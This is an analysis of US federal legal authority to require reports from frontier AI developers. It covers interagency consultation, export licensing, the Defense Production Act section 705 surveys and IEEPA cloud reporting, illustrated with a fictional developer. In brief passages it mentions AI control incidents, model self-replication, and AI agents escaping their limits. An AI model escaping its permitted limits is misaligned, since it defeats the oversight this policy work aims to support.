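Several departments can restrict exports or test a model for hacking ability, but nobody can require the basic safety work that would make a report informative. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, found several existing laws that could help with oversight, but concluded that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation. The government's most forceful action against a developer, in June 2026, supports that conclusion because it relied on an export law that may not cover ordinary use of a model.

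In the table, a dash means that the department has no clear general power or established role of that kind.

| Power | Commerce | State | Defense and NSA | Energy | DNI | Treasury | CISA | Overlap or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models by agreement | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Supports others | Overlap, mainly on hacking |
| Restrict dealings with foreigners | Most technology | Military items | – | Nuclear technology | – | Sanctions | – | Overlap |
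| Require reports through its own contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Overlap, but only for suppliers |
| Run compulsory surveys of defense industries | Yes | – | Jointly with Commerce | – | – | – | – | Some overlap |
| Require all frontier developers to report AI control incidents | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Nobody |
| Make a developer hand over an unreleased model | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Nobody clearly |
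| Require adequate safety measures | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Nobody |
| Block a release to Americans only | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Nobody, except perhaps over nuclear secrets |

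## How are the other departments consulted, and who wins a disagreement?

When a president tells the Commerce Department to act "in consultation with" other departments, Commerce must hear their views before it decides, but it can overrule all of them. A department that still disagrees can complain to the White House. In export licensing, by contrast, State, Defense and Energy can outvote Commerce, and almost every stage has a deadline.

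### What the three phrases require

"In consultation with", "in coordination with" and "with the concurrence of" have no single definition in US law. Congress uses all three in statutes, along with many variations, and presidents borrow them for executive orders. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, rank the statutory versions by how much they burden the agency that makes the decision. From lightest to heaviest:

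1. The agency may consult. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can ask any other federal agency about an application to register a pesticide, which it could probably have done anyway.
2. The agency must consult, but it decides how much weight to give the advice.
3. The agency must reply in public. Before EPA issues pesticide rules, it has to ask the Agriculture and Health departments for their opinions. If they answer in writing within 30 days, it has to publish their comments and its response.
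4. The agency must follow the advice unless doing so would conflict with its legal duties. Federal regulators who license hydroelectric dams work under this rule.
5. The agency must get the other's agreement. The same regulators need the Defense Secretary's concurrence before they authorize a natural gas terminal that would affect military training.

The AI orders never require the lead department to get another department's concurrence, which would give that department a veto. They also don't make the lead department publish a reply to the other departments' advice or justify rejecting it.

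The leading case on what counts as consultation is *California Wilderness v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2011), from a federal appeals court. Congress had told the Energy Department to study congestion on the electric grid "in consultation with affected States". The department invited comments from the public, including the states, and held a conference that state officials could attend. But it left the states out of an invitation-only workshop, did not show them its modeling data, and published the study without inviting them to confer on it.

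The court held that this was not consultation, because consulting someone means conferring with them before acting, not just letting them comment along with everyone else. It added that the states could not criticize the study properly without seeing the data behind it. The judges threw out the study and the power-line corridors that Energy had designated based on it, but they did not require Energy to accept the states' views when it tried again.

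An agency can meet the standard with some effort. The court contrasted Energy's conduct with EPA's in an earlier case, where EPA circulated a draft report to the states and put state representatives on a committee that met 14 times in three years. Three years would be too long for setting an AI threshold, but Commerce could reasonably share a draft and its supporting data, then hold a meeting while it was still willing to change the threshold.

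Being consulted also doesn't give a department the power to decide. Congress put Homeland Security in charge of a visa program for temporary workers and told it to consult other agencies, and the Labor Department argued that this entitled it to write its own rules. The Eleventh Circuit called that reading absurd in *Bayou Lawn & Landscape Servs. v. Sec'y of Labor* (2013), because any federal employee whom Homeland Security consulted could then make law. Another appeals court was more favorable to Labor, reasoning that Homeland Security could make its visa decisions depend on Labor's. The two departments issued new rules in April 2015, and a court then found the remaining lawsuit moot, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Bayou Lawn Landscape Services and Chamber of Commerce et al v Perez*.

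Under the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning, the Defense Department would have needed legal authority beyond its consulting role in the 2023 AI order to send developers its own questionnaire.

"In coordination with" is the vaguest of the three phrases. It suggests joint work but does not settle who prevails if the partners disagree. In the AI orders, it seems to mean something different from consultation. A clause in the 2023 order, published in the Federal Register, has Commerce coordinate with the White House science office and consult State and Health on screening purchases of synthetic DNA. Under the June 2026 order on pre-release testing, the lead departments must consult the officials it lists but can choose whom else to coordinate with. An agency on the consultation list therefore has a firmer claim to be heard than one that might be chosen for coordination, even though coordination is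 supposedly the closer form of involvement.

Departments can also sign a memorandum of understanding, which might, for example, commit Commerce to sharing developers' reports with Energy within a week. Freeman and Rossi note that these agreements look like contracts but courts generally won't enforce them. Most joint policymaking by agencies is voluntary, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*.

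### Can an outsider sue because a department was left out?

An outsider can sometimes sue an agency for failing to consult if a statute requires the consultation. In the electric grid case, Energy had to consult the states, but the Wilderness Society, an environmental group, filed the first of the 13 petitions against the department. The court would have excused Energy's failure to consult only if the failure clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the decision.

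If only an executive order requires consultation, a suit over an agency's failure to consult would almost certainly fail. The 2023 and 2026 AI orders both contain a standard clause denying that they create any right enforceable in court. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that courts can't directly review a president's actions under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how agencies make decisions. They can review an agency's actions to carry out an order and set them aside if they conflict with a statute. A developer could therefore argue that a Commerce rule exceeded the Defense Production Act, but not that Commerce failed to consult the State Department.

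The State Department would be no better placed to sue. Courts seldom hear disputes between departments that answer to the same president, because the president can settle them.

### What Commerce owed the others in 2023

The clause that let State, Defense, Energy and the DNI advise on the reporting thresholds gave them no vote, deadline or appeal, and did not require Commerce to explain why it rejected their advice.

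The order's interim thresholds further strengthened Commerce's position because they applied until Commerce replaced them. A department that wanted a threshold lower than the interim figure of 10^26 operations had to persuade Commerce to act.

There seems to be no public account of who met, what each department asked for or whether any objected. Commerce did reconsider the interim terms, since its draft rule redefined which clusters counted but kept the main threshold for models. The new definition could have come from Energy, whose laboratories run some of the world's largest computers, or from Commerce's own staff.

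The consultation clause did not require anyone to publish minutes. Someone could request the departments' emails under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can often withhold advice they received before making a decision. If the order had included the pesticide law's requirement for a public reply, anyone could look up what Defense had said.

### How export licensing settles disagreements

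*Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), Executive Order 12981, gave the departments a much more formal procedure for handling applications to Commerce for licenses to export "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. State, Defense and Energy can review any application. Clinton told Congress that the procedure would be more efficient and transparent for exporters while protecting national security. Commerce's export regulations still use the same basic system.

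| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | Commerce checks the application and sends it to the other departments | 9 days | 9 |
| Review | Each department recommends approval or denial | 30 days | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | 14 days | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
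| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
| President | The president | 5 days to appeal, no limit to decide | 90, for the appeal |

These deadlines add up to 90 days, the order's limit for resolving an application or referring it to the president. The process can take longer because some time doesn't count toward the limit, such as when the applicant is answering questions or a foreign government is giving assurances about how the buyer will use the goods.

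A department can't block a license by ignoring the application. Under the order, a department that misses the 30-day deadline, or recommends denial without giving reasons and a legal basis, counts as having no objection. A Senate-confirmed official has to sign the first appeal, and the head of the department has to sign the next. This should discourage departments from escalating small disagreements, though it could also discourage a junior official from pursuing a good objection when their boss is busy.

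Commerce has the advantage at first because its chair of the Operating Committee can overrule every other department. A 1996 amendment replaced this power with a majority vote in cases involving certain satellites and jet engine technology. Commerce loses its advantage on appeal, where it has one vote like the others. The 1995 order gave a fifth vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but that agency became part of State in 1999. That left four votes, and the order has no way to break a tie.

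Intelligence officials take part without voting. The order gave the CIA's Nonproliferation Center nonvoting seats on the two lower committees and gave the Director of Central Intelligence one on the cabinet-level board. The Director's job of overseeing the intelligence agencies later passed to the Director of National Intelligence. Intelligence officials could warn the departments that a buyer was a front for a foreign army, but the departments would still decide whether to allow the sale.

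### One dispute under both procedures

Suppose Defense wants developers to report any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, while Commerce wants to keep the threshold at 10^26. Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier examples, is planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations, so it would have to report only if Defense wins.

Under the 2023 order, Commerce must consult Defense, State, Energy and the DNI, but it makes the final decision. Suppose Defense sends Commerce a memo asking it to change the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and the other three agree. If Commerce meets them, considers their arguments and keeps the threshold, it has done everything the order requires. Its decision stands, and Larkspur does not have to report. The consultation could take a week or a year because the order sets no deadline, and Defense can only ask the White House to intervene.

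The export order does not cover AI thresholds, but a president could copy its procedure for them. The same dispute might then go like this:

1. Day 39. Defense has objected to Commerce's proposal in writing, and State and Energy support Defense.
2. Day 53. The chair of the Operating Committee, a Commerce appointee, decides to keep 10^26.
3. Day 58. Defense appeals.
4. Day 69. The assistant secretaries vote three to one for 10^25.
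5. Day 74. Commerce is now the dissenter, so it appeals to the cabinet-level board.
6. Day 85. The Commerce Secretary chairs the board, but loses there by three to one as well.
7. Day 90. Commerce has until today to write to the president. If it doesn't, the threshold falls to 10^25 and Larkspur has to report.

If State had sided with Commerce, the vote would have been tied two to two, and the president would probably have had to decide.

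The second procedure gives Defense a much better chance, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a better threshold. Commerce would have to process the extra reports and deal with the companies' complaints, while the three departments outvoting it would do none of that work. Similarly, Freeman and Rossi argue that shared authority in general can bring in expertise and protect against one agency's failure, but can also add costs and, at worst, lead to nobody acting.

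### How the foreign investment committee does it

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews whether foreign investments in American companies threaten national security. Treasury chairs it, and the voting members include Commerce, State, Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security. Unlike the export procedure, the committee has statutory authority, under a section of the Defense Production Act that does not expire.

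Its most useful feature for AI reporting is the separate role of the DNI, who must give the committee a threat analysis within 30 days of the start of a case. The statute gives the DNI no vote and no other policy role. The people who assess the threat therefore don't also weigh it against the benefits of the investment, and the members all get the same assessment before they debate the case.

In a similar system for AI, the DNI might have to report on what foreign militaries could do with a stolen model of a certain size, and the departments would debate the threshold only after that. Commerce could have asked for such an analysis in 2023, but the consultation clause did not require the DNI to write one.

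CFIUS has 45 days for a review and another 45 for an investigation, with a 15-day extension in extraordinary cases. The president then has 15 days to decide, which makes 120 in total, though companies often withdraw and refile to restart the review. Members try to reach a consensus and send the case to the president if they can't. In December 2024 they could not agree whether Nippon Steel should buy U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked the purchase within the deadline, in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it in June with conditions.

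### Speed, accountability and deadlock

Simple consultation is the fastest design if the lead department wants to act, because that department doesn't have to wait for a vote. It may be the slowest if the lead department would rather do nothing, because the other departments can't force a decision.

Old government audits of export licensing suggest that shared review need not be very slow. Congress's audit office found in 2001 that Commerce took about seven weeks on average to handle a license application, roughly as long as State took for military exports under a different procedure. In 1999, the inspectors general of six agencies reviewed the licensing system and broadly accepted its way of resolving disputes. Few cases went beyond the Operating Committee, perhaps because the chair usually made acceptable decisions or because the other departments didn't think an appeal was worth the trouble.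 Most license applications are routine, so neither audit is good evidence of how the departments would handle a bitter dispute over policy.

Consultation makes it easier to know whom to blame. If Commerce sets a bad threshold, Congress can call in the Commerce Secretary, who can't claim that the other departments forced the decision. If the departments decided by majority vote instead, each secretary could blame the others, and the public might never learn how they voted. Publishing the departments' written recommendations, with secrets removed, would largely fix this.

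The export procedure handles deadlock best at the lower levels, where silence counts as consent and a decision becomes final if nobody appeals in time. It works less well at the top, because a president who doesn't want to choose between two cabinet secretaries can leave the matter open indefinitely. The 15-day limit for CFIUS cases is a better rule. An AI order could easily include a similar limit, with a default threshold that takes effect if the president doesn't decide in time.

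### How the White House settles it

Many disagreements come up before the president signs an executive order. According to Richards, the White House budget office usually circulates a draft to the departments, often through three or more rounds of comments, and the Justice Department checks that it is legal. The president then receives the final text with a memo listing any remaining disagreements. A president can skip these steps without legal consequences. The Record reported that the White House scrapped the May draft of its testing order amid internal dissent.

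Once an order is in force, departments can take a dispute to the National Security Council. Working-level officials usually meet first, and the dispute then moves up to deputies and cabinet secretaries. The council advises the president, who makes the final decision. By law, its members include the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and the Treasury. The Commerce Secretary attends only if the president wants, so a department that has lost an argument at Commerce may get a more sympathetic hearing at the council.

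The budget office has more direct control over regulations. Executive Order 12866 (1993) requires agencies to send it their significant rules before publishing them. It normally has up to 90 days to review a rule, and it shares the draft with other interested departments. If Commerce had ignored Defense's memo about the threshold, Defense could have raised the same objection during this review, and Commerce could not have published the rule until the review was over. The president, or the vice president on the president's behalf, settles any conflict that the budget office can't. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) extends this review to independent regulators, so a reporting rule from the Federal Trade Commission would need it too.

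This review happens mostly out of public view. On February 26, 2026, BIS submitted a final rule on exporting American AI. It withdrew the rule 15 days later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), whose author could not tell why. Another department may have objected, or BIS may have wanted to rewrite the rule.

Even after the president settles a disagreement, the department responsible for carrying out his decision can delay. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia's AI chips to China three times in 2026, in May, in August and on November 5. The last time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the Situation Room, and the secretaries of State and Defense and the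 US Trade Representative sided with Bessent. They then went to the Oval Office, where Trump agreed with the majority. Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back", and six days later nothing had happened. The account comes from six unnamed sources. A Commerce spokesperson denied that the confrontation took place and did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

This dispute was about restricting companies, so the 90-day licensing procedure did not apply. A separate committee of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy can put a foreign company on the export blacklist by majority vote. Lutnick's opponents might have been able to outvote Commerce there, but Commerce would still have had to publish the listing and could have delayed it. Commerce could also delay any AI reporting rule it was in charge of, because it would have to publish the rule.

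Commerce issued an interim final rule on November 16, 11 days after the Oval Office meeting. The rule restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centers in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It is unclear whether this was the action Trump had approved, since the November 5 dispute was mainly about particular companies.

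## Which statutes allow the government to demand these reports?

The Defense Production Act gives the government its best legal basis for demanding regular reports from American AI developers. It was in force in early December 2026, but most of it was due to expire on December 11. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Export Control Reform Act also let the government require reports, but only about dealings with a foreign connection.

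| Statute | What the government can ask about | Foreign link needed? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Anything needed to administer the Act, including studies of defense industries | No | December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it |
| IEEPA | Transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest | Yes | None, but the president must renew the underlying emergency each year |
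| Export Control Reform Act | Exports and other controlled transfers | Yes, though the recipient can be a foreign employee in the United States | None |

### The words of section 705

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can also require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their premises and take sworn testimony.

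These powers are broad, but the information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforcing or administering the DPA and the rules and orders issued under it. The government therefore has to connect its questions to one of the Act's purposes, such as putting military orders ahead of civilian ones or helping a supplier expand.

In 2003 Congress added that the power includes getting information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defense. This addition is the clearest basis for BIS's surveys.

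Before the government uses the power, a competent official must also define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no "Federal or other responsible agency" already has adequate data. Both conditions could be hard to meet for AI, though they don't cause much trouble for a survey of, say, titanium suppliers.

### How the power reached Commerce

President Obama delegated most Defense Production Act powers in Executive Order 13603, in 2012. The power to prioritize defense orders goes to different departments depending on the resource. According to Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), Agriculture has this power for food, Energy for energy, and Transportation for civil transportation. The executive order gives Commerce "all other materials, services, and facilities", which includes AI because no other department is assigned it.

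The survey power comes from other parts of the same order. These direct Commerce to analyze whether the industrial base can support national defense, and allow department heads to use the president's information-gathering powers for their work under the Act. The Secretary of Commerce has delegated this responsibility to BIS.

President Trump has since changed some of the delegations, though apparently not this one. His March 2026 order, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*, lets the Energy Secretary use a power over energy supplies independently of Commerce.

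BIS's survey regulations are in part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS defines a survey's scope, checks that the data are not available elsewhere and sends a questionnaire with a deadline. Every recipient must return a complete response. A company must respond even if it has promised a business partner to keep the information secret, but BIS can excuse a company that has no physical presence in the United States. The rules also cover companies that are not defense contractors, so BIS could apply them to AI developers in January 2024.

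### Who can see the answers

Section 705 protects information if the president considers it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment, so a company doesn't have to prove that its answers contain trade secrets. The president can lift this protection only by finding that secrecy would harm national defense. An official who willfully leaks the answers commits a crime.

It is less clear whether BIS could share a developer's answers with the NSA or the Energy Department, because section 705 does not mention sharing within the government. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph to the section about information collected by the Office of Price Stabilization, which ran price controls during the Korean War. The paragraph prohibited disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress repealed it in 1992. The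 general rule that remains has no such wording about other agencies, which suggests that it restricts only disclosure outside the government. A developer could still argue that giving its security plans to another agency is disclosing them. A new reporting rule should settle this by listing the agencies that may see the answers.

BIS usually publishes its survey results as totals, which protects companies well in an industry with hundreds of them. Totals would protect frontier AI developers poorly. Suppose that only Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier examples, and one competitor have trained models above the threshold, and BIS reports that they used 9 × 10^26 operations between them. Larkspur could subtract its own 3 × 10^26 and learn that its competitor used 6 × 10^26. To avoid this, BIS might have to publish nothing, or only very general findings.

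### Is a recurring AI report an industry study?

BIS and the Biden White House held that the Defense Production Act authorizes these reports. They argued that frontier AI is part of the industrial base the Act lets the government study, because the armed forces increasingly depend on it. They also argued that AI changes so quickly that a single survey would soon be out of date.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued in 2024 that Biden had taken the Defense Production Act, a law meant to encourage production, and used it to restrain AI development. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, objected that there was no national emergency over AI. Critics also say that the Act concerns whether the country can make what it needs in a war, and that continuing supervision of AI safety is a different activity that Congress never authorized.

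Section 705 does not require an emergency, which answers that objection. The Act also covers more than physical supply. The 2003 sentence refers to the "capabilities" of the industrial base, not just its output, and the word "includes" means that industry studies are only one use of the power.

The current administration's use of the Act makes a narrow reading of "national defense" harder to justify. In October 2026 it put $42 million towards a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Trump had determined in April that gas capacity was critical to sustaining US defense operations. If a gas pipeline counts as national defense, it would be strange to exclude AI models that the military uses. But the pipeline money is a subsidy, and companies rarely sue over subsidies they are offered,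 so courts have had few chances to rule on whether such readings go too far.

The critics have a stronger argument based on the words "enforcement or the administration of this chapter", because the DPA has no program for making products safe for the public. BIS can say that it needs to know whether a model is reliable enough to use in a weapon, since the government might help pay for a more reliable model. BIS's reason for asking about self-replication is that the government might need to invest in countermeasures. That reason is weaker, because almost any fact about the economy might lead the government to invest in something.

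The 2024 draft's open list of topics is also a problem because the scope of an inquiry must be defined beforehand. BIS could have fixed this by setting the questions before each round, but it could not define one broad scope in 2024 and then ask any questions it wanted for years.

The condition about existing data has become more important since 2023, when no agency had a systematic account of the leading AI projects. By late 2026, some developers were giving models to the Commerce Department's testing center, and state laws were starting to produce safety documents and incident reports. The phrase "other responsible agency" could well include a state office. BIS could reply that these sources leave out planned training runs or details about security, but it would have to check, and might have to drop questions that another agency could already answer.

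Past surveys support each side on different points. BIS and its predecessors have studied products ranging from ball bearings to rocket engines, and some of their questions went beyond supply. For a study of counterfeit electronics published in 2010, BIS asked companies how many fakes they had come across, and found that incidents rose from 3,868 in 2005 to 9,356 in 2008. In 2011 it asked telecommunications companies about foreign equipment in their networks and about security incidents, including the discovery of unauthorized hardware. These surveys are good precedents for asking how an AI developer protects its weights, and perhaps for asking how often its agents have escaped their limits.

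But those surveys were separate studies and did not create a permanent duty to report. The November 2026 survey on 3D printing also fits the traditional pattern, since it is about the cost and time of qualifying parts for military use, according to Newsroom America.

BIS collects an annual report from defense exporters about "offsets", which are side deals such as a promise to buy parts from the customer's country. But Congress authorized that report in a different section of the DPA, section 723, which specifically requires Commerce to collect the information. Critics can argue that Congress writes a separate provision when it wants annual reports. BIS would answer that section 705 mentions "reports" without limiting how often the agency can require them, and that nothing prevents it from studying a fast-moving industry repeatedly.

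The January 2024 survey was probably lawful, at least for its questions about who was building large models and how they protected them. A yearly survey with a fixed set of questions would also have a good chance of being lawful. The quarterly draft was more vulnerable to challenge, mainly because it included open-ended questions and questions about dangers that had little to do with defense production.

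### How courts would read it now

Until 2024, BIS might have had some help from the courts, because under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court overturned that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on June 28, 2024, about ten weeks before BIS proposed its AI rule. Judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means. They can take an agency's view into account, especially if the agency has held it consistently for a long time, but they don't have to follow it.

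*Loper Bright* only partly weakens BIS's position, because the Court also recognized that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion on purpose. The Court mentioned "appropriate" as a word that can do this, and section 705 contains both that word and "in his discretion". A court would probably decide without deference whether BIS's project counts as administering the DPA or as an industry study. If it does, the court would probably give BIS considerable freedom to choose the questions, as long as BIS gave sensible reasons.

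For example, a court would probably let BIS choose between a threshold of 10^25 operations and one of 10^26, but BIS could not count on the same deference if it interpreted the DPA as a law about AI safety.

The major questions doctrine could be a bigger obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of vast economic and political significance. The Court is particularly suspicious when an agency finds such a power in an old statute. An opponent of AI reporting would point out that Congress passed the DPA in 1950, has debated AI legislation for years, and has never told BIS to oversee AI models.

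BIS could reply that its 2024 rule only asked for information. The rule would not have let BIS stop anyone from training or releasing a model. BIS expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $750,000 at $150 an hour. By comparison, the student debt program that the Court struck down in 2023 would have cost about $400 billion. Economic significance is therefore hard to show, and the case would depend on whether reporting was politically significant enough by itself.

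Requiring these reports probably isn't a major question, because agencies have long demanded information from industries that they otherwise regulate little. A court might think differently if BIS used the reports to pressure companies into delaying their models. The major questions doctrine would then be a serious threat, since section 705 contains no authority to control releases.

### Is section 705 in force?

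Section 705 was in force in early December 2026. Congress has extended the Act's main provisions three times since they expired in 2025, each time for a few months.

| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Most of the Act expired | None |
| November 12, 2025 | A spending law revived it | January 30, 2026 |
| December 2025 | The annual defense policy law extended it | September 30, 2026 |
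| September 2, 2026 | Another spending law extended it | December 11, 2026 |

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lapsed for about six weeks in 2025, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress extended it that November (Congressional Research Service, December 2, 2025) and again in the defense policy law (Congressional Research Service, February 2026). The latest extension, in the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, moves the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, and makes no other change to the DPA (Congressional Record, 2026). The same law funds the government until that day, as Smith (2026) reports in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, so the DPA and government funding could lapse together if Congress fails to agree on spending.

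The Act has lapsed before. Congress has reauthorized it at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* show that Congress missed five expiry dates between 1990 and 1992, twice by a few days and once by almost ten months. It backdated the last three of these late extensions to cover the gaps. Because Congress could do so again, a company that receives a survey during a lapse would be wise to keep it.

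The information power might survive a lapse of the Act. Section 705 applies while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". If that phrase controls, BIS could keep demanding information until December 2028 even if Congress did nothing. But the expiry clause lists the sections that survive, and section 705 is not on the list. A company could argue that the expiry clause overrides the two-year extension in section 705.

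Courts try to give effect to every word of a statute, so a judge would probably give the two-year phrase some meaning. It most naturally covers unfinished matters from before the expiry, such as whether companies obeyed orders already issued. A new AI survey would be harder to justify, because the information must still help administer the Act, and most of the Act would have expired. BIS might start a survey during a lapse and hope that Congress renewed the law, but it could not count on a court to enforce the survey.

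The DPA Modernization Act would provide a longer-term renewal, extending the expiring provisions to September 30, 2031, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It had no companion bill in the Senate as of August. Representative Davidson also offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

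The main changes the Research Service describes are about subsidies, critical minerals and which officials make decisions. One would let the government prioritize defense orders only in declared emergencies and disasters. None would authorize or forbid AI reporting, and none of the three recent extensions seems to have done so. A future administration might claim that Congress approved BIS's reading by renewing section 705 without objecting. That argument would be weak because Trump had already revoked the AI order and members were voting mainly on government funding and defense policy.

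### IEEPA and the customers of cloud companies

IEEPA, which Congress passed in 1977, lets the president regulate or block many kinds of transactions after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. It also lets the president require any person to keep full records of those transactions and to provide information about them "in the form of reports or otherwise".

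The government has tried to use this power to find out who rents American computers. On January 19, 2021, Trump ordered Commerce to write a rule requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers to hide where they were. Biden's 2023 order added a duty to report foreign customers who were training powerful AI models.

Commerce proposed a rule covering both subjects in January 2024. It would have worked like this:

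1. A cloud company sets up a program for checking who its customers are and whether they are foreign.
2. It describes the program to Commerce and certifies each year that the program is up to date.
3. If it learns that a foreign customer is training a large model that could help with malicious hacking, it reports this to Commerce within 15 days.
4. Commerce can ask follow-up questions, and in some cases can restrict or prohibit a foreign customer's account.

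Commerce does not seem to have finished the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order, which had told Commerce to write the part about AI training. Trump's 2021 order apparently still stands, so Commerce could still finish the part about identity checks. A new order could restore the AI reports.

This approach would have filled a gap in the BIS draft, which did not apply to a foreign laboratory training models abroad. If such a laboratory rented American computers, the cloud company would have had to report it. But IEEPA can't replace the DPA for domestic developers. If Larkspur trains a model in its own data center in Ohio, with no foreign investor, supplier or customer, there is no foreign interest for the president to regulate.

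The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on February 20, 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs on most of the world under the Act's power to "regulate" imports. The Court held by six votes to three that this power does not include the power to tax. Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him on that point. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

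*Learning Resources* should do little harm to a reporting rule, because the Act expressly grants the power to require reports, and nobody has to infer it from a vague verb. The identity checks are more vulnerable to legal challenge. To find its foreign customers, a cloud company would have to check its American ones too, and IEEPA does not clearly let the government regulate an American's purchase of computing from an American company. Commerce would have to argue that the checks are a necessary part of regulating foreign transactions, and a court would examine that argument more closely after *Learning Resources*.

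The three dissenters in the case objected to using the major questions doctrine against the president in foreign affairs, but they have supported it in domestic cases. A DPA rule about American developers would be mainly domestic, even though its legal basis is national defense, so the government could not assume that those justices would exempt it from the doctrine.

### Reports under export law

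The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce require records and other information from people subject to it, even without an emergency. BIS already uses export law to collect regular reports. For instance, companies that export certain encryption products must report on them once or twice a year. That requirement is a better precedent for a recurring reporting duty than anything BIS has done under section 705.

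In January 2025, just before Biden left office, BIS also issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The June 2026 action against Anthropic suggests that the administration did not intend to leave models out of export controls altogether.

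A future rule could use the same approach to get reports. Suppose BIS required a license to send the weights of a frontier model abroad, but waived it for developers that described their security measures every six months. If Larkspur wanted to run its model in a data center in France, it would either apply for a license or send the reports. BIS would get information about Larkspur's security without relying on the DPA.

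The government would learn little from the export rule about a model that never left the country. If Larkspur kept the weights in Ohio and let only US citizens and permanent residents work with them, the rule would give it no reason to report. Whether Larkspur would also have to stop serving foreign users depends on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, which is unsettled. The subjects that reporting conditions could cover are also limited. A condition about weight security is closely related to exports, but one requiring Larkspur to disclose every failed safety test would invite the same complaint as the DPA draft, that BIS was using one kind of law to achieve the purpose of another.

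## What happens to a company that does not report?

A frontier developer that filed no reports in December 2026 would break no federal reporting rule, so no agency could punish it for that alone. That would change if BIS sent it a compulsory survey under the DPA. BIS could then issue a subpoena, and the Justice Department could seek a court order or prosecute, but Commerce could not impose a fine itself. It can do so when a company misses a report required under export law or IEEPA, up to about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

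### Refusing a survey under the DPA

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out its survey procedures in a 2015 rule, *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950*. Suppose BIS sends Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier examples, a survey about its next training run, and Larkspur decides not to answer.

1. The demand. The survey arrives with a deadline, which Larkspur lets pass. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government can't penalize Larkspur for this unless the survey displays a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS planned to use an existing number for its 2024 AI rule, according to the Federal Register.
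2. The subpoena. BIS can issue a subpoena for the same information, as Code of Federal Regulations' *Consequences of failure to comply* provides. Larkspur can refuse this too, and BIS has no power of its own to force it to comply.
3. The referral. BIS asks the Justice Department to go to court, because the DPA puts all litigation under the Attorney General's control. The department might decline if it has more urgent cases or doubts that it would win.
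4. The court order. The government applies to a federal district court where Larkspur has its offices or does business. Larkspur can argue there that the DPA doesn't cover BIS's questions. If the judge disagrees, the court orders Larkspur to answer.
5. Contempt. If Larkspur disobeys the order, the judge can hold it in contempt of court and fine it until it complies.
6. Prosecution. The Justice Department can also charge Larkspur, or the executives who made the decision, with willfully failing to answer. The maximum penalty in section 705 is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

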